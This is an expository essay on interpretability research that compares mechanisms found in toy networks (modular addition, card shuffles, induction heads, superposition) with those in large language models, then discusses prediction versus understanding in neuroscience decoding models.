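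Researchers still use the toy model because its true features are known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a version with 100 features and 20 dimensions to study whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. Researchers can measure superposition exactly in the toy network and raise or lower it by changing the sparsity, but they can't measure it exactly in a real network because nobody has a list of its features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes networks that store some features without overlap, those that store more by letting them overlap, and those that store every feature.

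### Two ways to add on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks can learn different algorithms for the same simple task. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one with one whose attention was fixed, so that it always treated both numbers alike. Both learned to add perfectly, and both arranged the numbers in circles. The ordinary transformer added angles, a method the paper calls the Clock algorithm, while the other used a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

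A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a circle of seven, the point halfway between 3 and 5 lies on the line through the centre and 4. The points halfway between 2 and 6 and between 0 and 1 lie on the same line, on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, so the network only has to find which slices the halfway point is in. Finding the slices requires absolute values, which neurons can compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention makes easier.

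The two algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. In the Pizza algorithm, the right answer's score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7, the score is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6. In the Clock algorithm, it is 1 for all three sums. When the two numbers are on almost opposite sides of the circle, the point halfway between them is so close to the centre that the Pizza algorithm gives all the possible answers nearly the same score. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues found that their Pizza network had an accuracy of 33 per cent when they left it only one circle and 91 per cent when they left it three.

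Zhong and colleagues also checked both formulas against the Pizza network's scores when it had only one circle. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula was the wrong explanation for this network, but it fitted well enough that a researcher who had considered only the Clock algorithm might have accepted it and attributed the remaining quarter to noise.

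They then trained many one-layer transformers with different widths and attention strengths. Networks with strong attention generally used the Clock algorithm and networks with weak attention the Pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock. At some attention strengths, therefore, a correct explanation of a narrow network could be wrong for a wider network of the same design trained on the same task.

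Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the researchers' strict test for circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later.

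Other work has found more agreement between networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, uses the same trigonometric method as Nanda and colleagues' transformer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that covers the known cases. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends partly on how detailed the description is. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles, but predicting which sums a damaged network will have trouble with requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

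Addition is also an unusually convenient task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly because they have no analytical algorithm for researchers to look for.

### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Zhong and colleagues compared different networks, but researchers have also disagreed about networks of the same design trained on the same task. In this task, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and one of them always matches the combined effect.

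Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles it is given. Mathematicians know how to choose matrices so that this product is the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network would then give the highest score to the answer whose matrix equals the product. Adding angles on a clock is a special case in which each matrix stands for a rotation.

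For shuffles, the network mainly used two families of matrices. The simpler one represents a shuffle as 1 if an even number of swaps would produce it and −1 if an odd number would. The other gives each candidate answer a score one less than the number of cards it puts in the same place as the right answer. These two patterns explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues recalculated the loss on test examples using only them and found it was 70 per cent lower than the original loss.

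Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They say that the neurons check where particular cards end up. One neuron, for example, checks whether the bottom card, in place 5, finishes on top, in place 1. The first shuffle moves the bottom card to some place k and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for k from 1 to 5. The second shuffle brings the card in some place m to the top and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for m from 1 to 5. The contributions cancel exactly when k and m are equal, meaning that the bottom card finishes on top. Because the neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. Together, the two neurons compute a distance in the same way as the six-weight network. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting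 and final places, the network can identify any shuffle of five cards.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the network's scores. If the network gives each candidate a point for every card that the candidate puts where the checks indicate, the candidate's score is the number of cards in the right place, which is one more than the score from Chughtai and colleagues' second family. The 84.8 per cent is therefore evidence for both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues also found that they could read the matrices for the combined shuffle from the neurons' outputs. This does not show that the network multiplied matrices, because anyone who knows where each card ends up can work out the matrices for the combined shuffle.

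Researchers have to look at single neurons to decide between the two accounts. Stander and colleagues noticed that before the network replaces negative sums with zero, almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, as their explanation requires. They also tested the circuit's properties by changing parts of it. Their account is more specific about the neurons, so it could more easily have been proved wrong. But they found it very difficult to be confident in an interpretation, even on a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, and it took them extensive effort to work out why the two accounts diverged.

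Chughtai and colleagues were mainly interested in universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. They distinguished a strong version, in which the same circuits appear every time, from a weak version, in which networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their networks differed in which families of matrices they used, how many they used and in what order they learned them. This supports only the weak version, which also fits the varying frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

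### Proof length as a measure of understanding

When two explanations fit a network about equally well, it would help to measure how much each one explains. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using an explanation to prove that the network is accurate. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy high.

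In one experiment, researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. They give far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by 1, so if the numbers are 12, 20, 35 and 36, the network gives 36 about three-quarters of its attention.

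The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. This gives the network's exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation shortens the proof by showing which cases can be handled together. For instance, the order of the numbers hardly affects the network's attention, so the proof can check one worst case instead of every order. Much smaller numbers get almost no attention, so the proof can group them and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them could.

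Gross and colleagues also counted "unexplained dimensions", the number of quantities still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were right. The table shows five of their 102 types of proof, with the numbers of operations and dimensions rounded.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
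| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also the network's preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| The assumption that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The second proof, which uses a little understanding of the network, needs only about a four-millionth of the operations of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally higher for networks that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. The relation was only moderately strong, but it is some evidence that the guarantee reflects how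 faithful an explanation is.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method applies to any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers came up with it. In principle, they could turn both accounts of the card shuffles into proofs and compare them. But one account might give a shorter proof and the other a higher guarantee, so this measure too gives only a partial ordering.

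The measure is weak evidence of how well a person understands the network, because a computer checks the proof and an engineer could run it without being able to predict a single answer. A low guarantee also doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. The last proof in the table guaranteed only 67.5 per cent accuracy for networks that are right 99.9 per cent of the time, largely because it had to assume the worst about everything it left out.

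This pessimism becomes a serious problem when errors pass from one step to the next. Suppose an approximation is off by at most 10 per cent at each of four steps. A proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine must allow for a total error of 46 per cent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step, and they say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. Their networks also had a single attention-only layer, and more layers would give errors more chances to build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for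 why such errors stay small in practice. If they are right, somebody could correctly identify every important mechanism in a network and still be unable to prove that the network works.

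## Do findings from small networks hold in large ones? Comparisons across sizes

The toy networks in these experiments had only a few layers and learned a single artificial task. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights, and they learn from ordinary text. Researchers have tested several findings from small networks in much larger ones, and some have held up better than others.

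### Induction heads

A language model that reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" will probably predict "sat" next. In a small transformer, two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction together.

1. The first head copies information about each word into the network's record of the word after it. The record for "sat" then includes the fact that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the second head attends to the earlier word whose record has "cat" as its predecessor. That word is "sat", and the head raises its score.

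Researchers call the second head an induction head. The same pair can continue a meaningless sequence, for instance by predicting "seven" after "fork seven blue fork", because its rule works for any words. The second head depends on the first one's output, so induction heads appear in transformers with two layers but not in those with one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

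"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers. Switching off the induction heads in small ones greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly about timing. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads form during a short period early in training, and the model gains most of its in-context learning in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

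| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models that also have layers of neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Timing is weaker evidence than switching heads off, because both changes might result from something else that models learn in the same period. The large models' weights were also too complicated to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by what they did with repeated random tokens. A head could pass this test and still work differently from the pair of heads in a small transformer. In-context learning also involves much more than literal repetition. To account for most of it, the heads would have to match similar words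 as well as identical ones, so that what a text said about a cat could help predict what it will say about a kitten. Olsson and colleagues found heads that seemed to handle quite abstract patterns, which makes their proposal plausible for large models but doesn't establish it.

Researchers have since switched off induction heads in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did far worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. This is good causal evidence that induction heads matter in models much larger than the original two-layer networks, at least for artificial sequences. The largest model may have had another way of doing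 the task, or the researchers may have missed some of its induction heads.

Differences other than model size also matter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads take longer to emerge when training sequences are longer. A small model trained on short sequences could therefore be a poor guide to when the heads will appear in a large model trained on long ones.

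### Addition in large language models

Nanda and colleagues' toy network learned to add by turning numbers into angles, but it was trained only on modular sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in three general language models with between 6 and 8 billion weights each. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent.

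Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers that differ by a multiple of a circle's period share a place on it, as 2, 12 and 62 do on the circle with period 10. For 27 + 35, that circle separates the sum, 62, from 61 and 63 but not from 52 or 72. On the circle with period 100, which complements it, 52 and 72 are 36 degrees away from 62, while 61 and 63 are less than four degrees away.

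To test this description, they ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced its internal record of the first number with the record of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. They then repeated this with a replacement calculated from their formula, which has only nine quantities (one for the line and two for each circle). At the layer where it worked best, the formula had 86 per cent of the real record's effect. A standard statistical summary, also with nine quantities, had 74 per cent.

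This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-J uses the circles. The evidence that it combines them by the Clock algorithm, as the toy network did, is less direct, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum. They also warn that a model could use the Clock alongside other methods. The position of the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'.

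In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already given a seemingly contrary account. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make certain answers more likely. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in the smaller Llama raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, 158, but many of them add a little to its score.

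In the smaller Llama, Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic, by a measure based on the right answer's score. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to keep the circuit working, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. These results support the idea that neurons for different rules help solve different problems, though the researchers had chosen the types of rule by looking at patterns that people could recognise.

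The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave with period 2. A neuron that responds to answers within a range gives roughly the same information as a position on a large circle. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. One could call this an algorithm or a pair of heuristics.

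Some of the disagreement is real. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circular representations as only part of the mechanism, because many other kinds of rule contribute across the four operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main claim is about addition, and their formula did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. So the circles may explain most of how these models add, but not how they do arithmetic in general.

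Pythia's arithmetic also developed differently from that of the toy network, whose method replaced memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia from step 23,000 of its training, the first point they examined at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced another method.

### Six months after August

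Months repeat in a cycle of twelve, so they are a natural place to look for modular addition in a language model. Llama-3.1-8B represents their names in a circle. Someone who had studied the toy networks might therefore expect it to answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places round a circle of twelve.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does the addition on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and it uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

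Their experiments separate the two explanations well. "Three months after June" and "fifteen months after June" are both September, so the two answers would have the same position on a circle of twelve, but ordinary addition gives 9 and 21. Feucht and colleagues took part of the model's internal record while it answered questions about months and inserted it into unrelated sums. The model then gave different numbers for questions that had the same month as the answer. In over 60 per cent of cases it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (14 or 114 for six months after August), and it never gave a month. In the reverse experiment, they inserted the record from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February".

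They also found out where some of the model's mistakes come from. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, the inserted record still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn 30 into June.

Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers instead switched off all the layer's other neurons, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group handles one circle. In the group with period 2, one neuron responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and another when two even numbers are added. These neurons are both heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' sense and parts of a trigonometric method that Kantamneni and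 Tegmark describe, which is probably the best evidence that the two accounts can be reconciled.

The toy networks therefore suggested the right components, circles with several periods, but the wrong procedure. Llama did not use a circle of twelve as predicted, presumably because it had learned ordinary addition from its training text and could reuse it. A network trained only on modular sums has nothing to reuse. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently, and they have not explained how Llama gets from 14 to February.

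### Dictionaries of features

If language models store overlapping features, as Elhage and colleagues' toy model did, researchers need a way to separate them. They have most often used dictionary learning with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the language model's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list.

If x is the activity of a layer, the autoencoder approximates it by

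x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that stands for a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part is the approximation error. The second part penalises feature activity in proportion to λ, so that the autoencoder leaves most features at zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activities 3 and 4, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or 5 units of the third, at a penalty of 5λ. Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the second because its penalty is smaller.

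In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a one-layer transformer. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's short summary of the paper. Many people doubted that the method would work on a model of commercial size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries and counted how many features were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

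| Features in the dictionary | Share that were never active | Features that were active, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they artificially increased the feature's activity, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Other features responded to sarcasm, errors in code and discussions of the brain. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity. Nobody knows how much of the model's computation depends on the rest. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured what the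 model computes.

### Whether the extracted features confirm the toy theory

Researchers found features in a large model that people can recognise and that change the model's behaviour in the expected way. They could have found only gibberish, so this is some evidence that the toy model was right about the general picture. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the method assumes much of what it would have to prove. Templeton and colleagues present dictionary learning as the natural approach if one already believes that networks represent features as directions and store more of them than they have dimensions. An autoencoder with a penalty on activity is pushed towards a sparse description of whatever data it is given, even if the network being studied has no such list of features.

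They found that a dictionary needs to be larger to include features for rarer concepts. This seems to confirm the toy theory's emphasis on how rare a feature is, but it could easily be a fact about dictionaries rather than about the network. A short English dictionary leaves out rare words because it has limited space, which isn't evidence of how people store words in their heads.

A better test is whether different autoencoders find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can work well even if its features are not reproducible, and cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. If two autoencoders describe a layer equally well but find different features, at least one of them has not found the set of features the network itself uses, and perhaps neither has.

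There is also evidence against the strictest version of the assumption that each feature is a direction. Llama represents months in a circle, and the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represent numbers on several circles and a line. An autoencoder might split such a circle into separate features, one for each part, and researchers who looked at the features one at a time could miss the circle. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition is only one hypothesised reason why a neuron responds to unrelated things. Large models probably do pack many features into overlapping directions, as the toy theory holds, but the extracted features don't show that large models do this in the same way as the toy model, let alone that they arrange features in pentagons.

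### Following one answer through a model

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, researchers first train a substitute network that reproduces the model's computation with sparse, more interpretable units. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. These contributions form a graph with millions of connections, and the researchers keep only the most important.

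For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital, and the model answers "Austin". The model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it both works out the answer in steps and uses a shortcut. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the circuit isn't unique to one company's model.

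An attribution graph is itself a simplified, scaled-down version of a large network. It reconstructs the model only approximately, and the parts it cannot capture go into error terms that nobody can interpret. Researchers also group several related features under one label, such as "Texas". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which studies Gemma-2-2B using about 2.5 million features across 26 layers, also keeps attention frozen. Its graphs therefore don't explain why the model attends to particular words, which would leave out the most interesting part of how induction heads work.

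### Circuits at several sizes

In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues tested whether methods for studying circuits in small models would still work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They studied how Chinchilla, after identifying the right answer to a multiple-choice question, outputs the matching letter. The circuit was easier to locate than to understand. The methods found a small set of heads and neuron layers that mattered. The researchers could partly explain some of the heads as tracking an item's place in a list, but this explanation was incomplete when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

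In 2024, Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, a fortyfold range. Abilities tended to appear after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. The attention heads involved in a task sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and it could recur across sizes. This is encouraging for the study of small language models, although the largest Pythia model tested was still much smaller than Chinchilla.

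A match between circuits may also show less than it appears to, because a large model can have several circuits for the same task. Queloz and Beckmann describe experiments by Chen and colleagues (2026) on GPT-2, an older language model. Chen and colleagues searched for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Across twenty searches, they found several circuits with little overlap. If one of these resembled the circuit in a small network, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the large model depended on it. Switching that circuit off might not settle whether the model depended on it either, because other parts of the model can compensate. For example, if researchers suppress one of the heads that copy "Mary" when GPT-2 has to complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", later heads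 can take over.

In 2025 OpenAI took another approach and trained transformers to be easier to analyse. Nearly all the weights in these weight-sparse transformers are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark, the researchers could isolate small circuits whose parts had recognisable functions. For a given size, a sparser model is easier to understand but predicts less well. Making the models larger improves this trade-off, but OpenAI had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

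A circuit in a sparse model shows only how an ordinary model might produce its behaviour, since the ordinary model may use its many extra connections to do the task differently. OpenAI therefore trained connections that translate between the activity of a sparse model and that of an ordinary one, so that a change in the sparse model would have a corresponding effect in the ordinary one. The results were preliminary. If this works at larger sizes, researchers will be able to test an explanation on the ordinary model without first finding the circuit there.

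### Why scaling laws predict loss but not mechanism

Developers can often predict a large model's loss from those of smaller ones by means of a scaling law. Typically the loss L falls as a power of the amount of computation C used for training:

L = aC^(−k)

where a and k are constants that developers estimate from small models. If ten times the computation reduces the loss from 4 to 3.6, another ten times should reduce it to 3.24.

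Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to choose the settings for their autoencoders. Loss fell predictably as they used more computation, but they could not have predicted from the curve that the largest dictionary would have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They call the loss only a proxy for whether the features are interpretable and explain what the model does, which is what they care about.

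One reason for this limitation is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible answers has a loss of ln(100), or about 4.6, on those tokens. If a larger model has learned to add and always gets them right, its average loss over all text falls by only 0.00046, which is too small a change to notice on the loss curve.

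Two models can also have the same loss but work differently. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both add perfectly, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Sometimes a change of mechanism is visible in the loss. When induction heads form, for example, the training curve has a bump, but researchers had to look inside the models to find out what had changed.

### Peas, mice and abilities that appear only at scale

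People who defend toy networks compare them to Mendel's peas as well as to laboratory mice. Mendel could isolate and count the traits of peas, which helped him discover regularities of heredity. These comparisons also suggest that conclusions from toy networks should be modest. After his drugs cured cancer in mice, the medical researcher Judah Folkman told a reporter that doctors could probably cure a mouse with cancer, without claiming the same for people.

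Olsson and colleagues mention multi-digit addition as an ability that can appear abruptly as models grow. The objection that some abilities exist only at scale applies to studying a small general language model to explain something only a large one can do. It applies less to toy networks, since researchers can train a tiny network on one task until it performs perfectly. One-layer networks can learn modular addition that Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights, cannot reliably do when the problem is stated explicitly. But as the case of the months showed, a specialised network may learn a different method from the one a general model uses.

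Abrupt improvements can also come partly from how people score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent as models get larger, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A researcher who looked only at whole answers might think the smallest model lacked the ability, when it gets half the digits right and its mechanism could be worth studying. However, steady improvement doesn't guarantee that the mechanism stays the same, because a larger model might improve by adding a new method to the old one.

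Unlike doctors, who use mice partly because they may not experiment freely on people, researchers can experiment on a large network as much as they like if its owner gives them access. They can therefore study the large network directly instead of using a small one as a stand-in. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in her side, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The attribution graph showed that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis that had also been active in the graph.

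No toy network could have shown that this model considered pre-eclampsia. But the graph covers only one prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann conclude that it supports trust only for this kind of diagnosis in this kind of case. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their toy network covers every sum it can receive. Direct study of large models also relies on ideas and methods that came from small ones. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer before using them on Claude, and Feucht and colleagues knew to look for circles in Llama because others had found them in networks that could only add.

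## Small and large network models of the brain, behaviour and language

Electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement, can pick up signals that indicate which way a paralysed person is trying to move her arm. A program called a decoder turns these signals into movements of a robotic arm or a cursor. Some decoders are simple formulas and others are neural networks, so researchers can compare what they learn from each about the same part of the brain.

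### Better decoders that are harder to understand

*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes three generations of decoders. The first, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The decoder adds up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 20 times a second more than usual, and an otherwise similar one that prefers "left" fires 10 times more, the decoder predicts a movement about 27 degrees left of straight down. Anyone who knows the rule can see that more activity in the second neuron would turn the predicted movement further left.

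Engineers used the algorithm for nearly three decades, although it falsely assumes that a typical neuron's firing follows a cosine curve around its preferred direction and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. The second generation, the Kalman filter, also treats the relation between firing and movement as linear, but it makes the movement less jittery by combining the signals with a prediction of where the arm is heading. For the third generation, Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on recordings of neurons and movements. The network was faster and more accurate than the best Kalman filter and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the signals, but its builders could not say, even roughly, how the speed of an intended movement was related to a neuron's firing.

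Models of vision have developed in a similar way. The earliest ones assume that a neuron adds up the light in some parts of its field of view, subtracts the light in others, and fires accordingly. They predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on photographs. Later models add simple formulas for how neurons inhibit each other, but they still don't predict responses to natural scenes well. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, do much better. McIntosh and colleagues trained one on retinal cells' responses to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when they trained it only on white noise, like the picture on an untuned television, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

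Chirimuuta applies de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility directly to these models. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) points out that the test was framed mainly for sciences like physics, whereas neuroscience has many models but no comparable fundamental theories. According to Chirimuuta, four features made the older models intelligible:

- A simple circuit diagram could show how neurons might produce the responses.
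- The models stated assumptions about what the neurons encode.
- They were linear or nearly so, which means that the output changed in proportion to the input.
- The modeller knew the function that turned inputs into outputs.

The networks she discusses lack all four. They predict well because they can approximate a complicated nonlinear function, but that complexity also makes them hard to reason about. She argues that the trade-off will persist even if researchers learn to write down the function inside a trained network, because the function would have far more terms than the old formulas and nobody could see at a glance what changing one term would do.

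She expects the trade-off where a system is complex and nonlinear and researchers want to predict its behaviour outside the laboratory, but she doesn't claim that it holds everywhere in science. If researchers had wanted only to predict responses to bars of light, the early models might have seemed adequate. She also concludes that false models can provide understanding, since the population vector algorithm rests on false assumptions but still helps scientists think about the motor cortex.

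Chirimuuta's examples are all either short formulas that people wrote or networks that nobody had tried to shrink. Her argument would be weaker if some models were nearly as small as the formulas and as accurate as the networks.

### Understanding the model or the brain

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that a more accurate model may be harder to understand, but they deny that scientists who use it must therefore understand the brain less well. Their example is a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he can use it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five, each with a different weight. She always forgets the fifth and makes mistakes in her arithmetic, but her predictions are still better than Bob's.

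Suppose that the behaviour is a number, y, which depends on the factors as follows:

y = 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

If every factor is 10, y is 27. Bob predicts 20 and Alice, if her arithmetic is right, predicts 26. If the third factor then rises to 20, y rises by 7. Alice can predict this, but Bob's model implies no change in y. Alice therefore understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although she understands her own model less well than he understands his.

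This shows that an accurate model someone only half understands can be more useful than a simple one she has mastered. It doesn't show that neural networks are like Alice's model. Alice knows what her factors are and roughly how much each matters. A neuroscientist with a trained network may know neither, and her good predictions may come entirely from running it. Crook and Kästner acknowledge that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

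Crook and Kästner answer part of this objection by distinguishing two reasons why a network is opaque. First, training produces a solution without an explanation, so researchers have to find the explanation afterwards. Second, that explanation may be complicated. Chirimuuta thinks the second problem would remain even if researchers solved the first. But Crook and Kästner cite a study by Cammarata and colleagues of the part of InceptionV1, an image classification network, that detects curves. This part has more than 50,000 weights, yet the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences and rebuild the circuit by hand. So at least part of a large network can be much simpler than one would expect from its number of weights. The rest of InceptionV1 may not be as simple, and its builders did not design it as a model of the brain.

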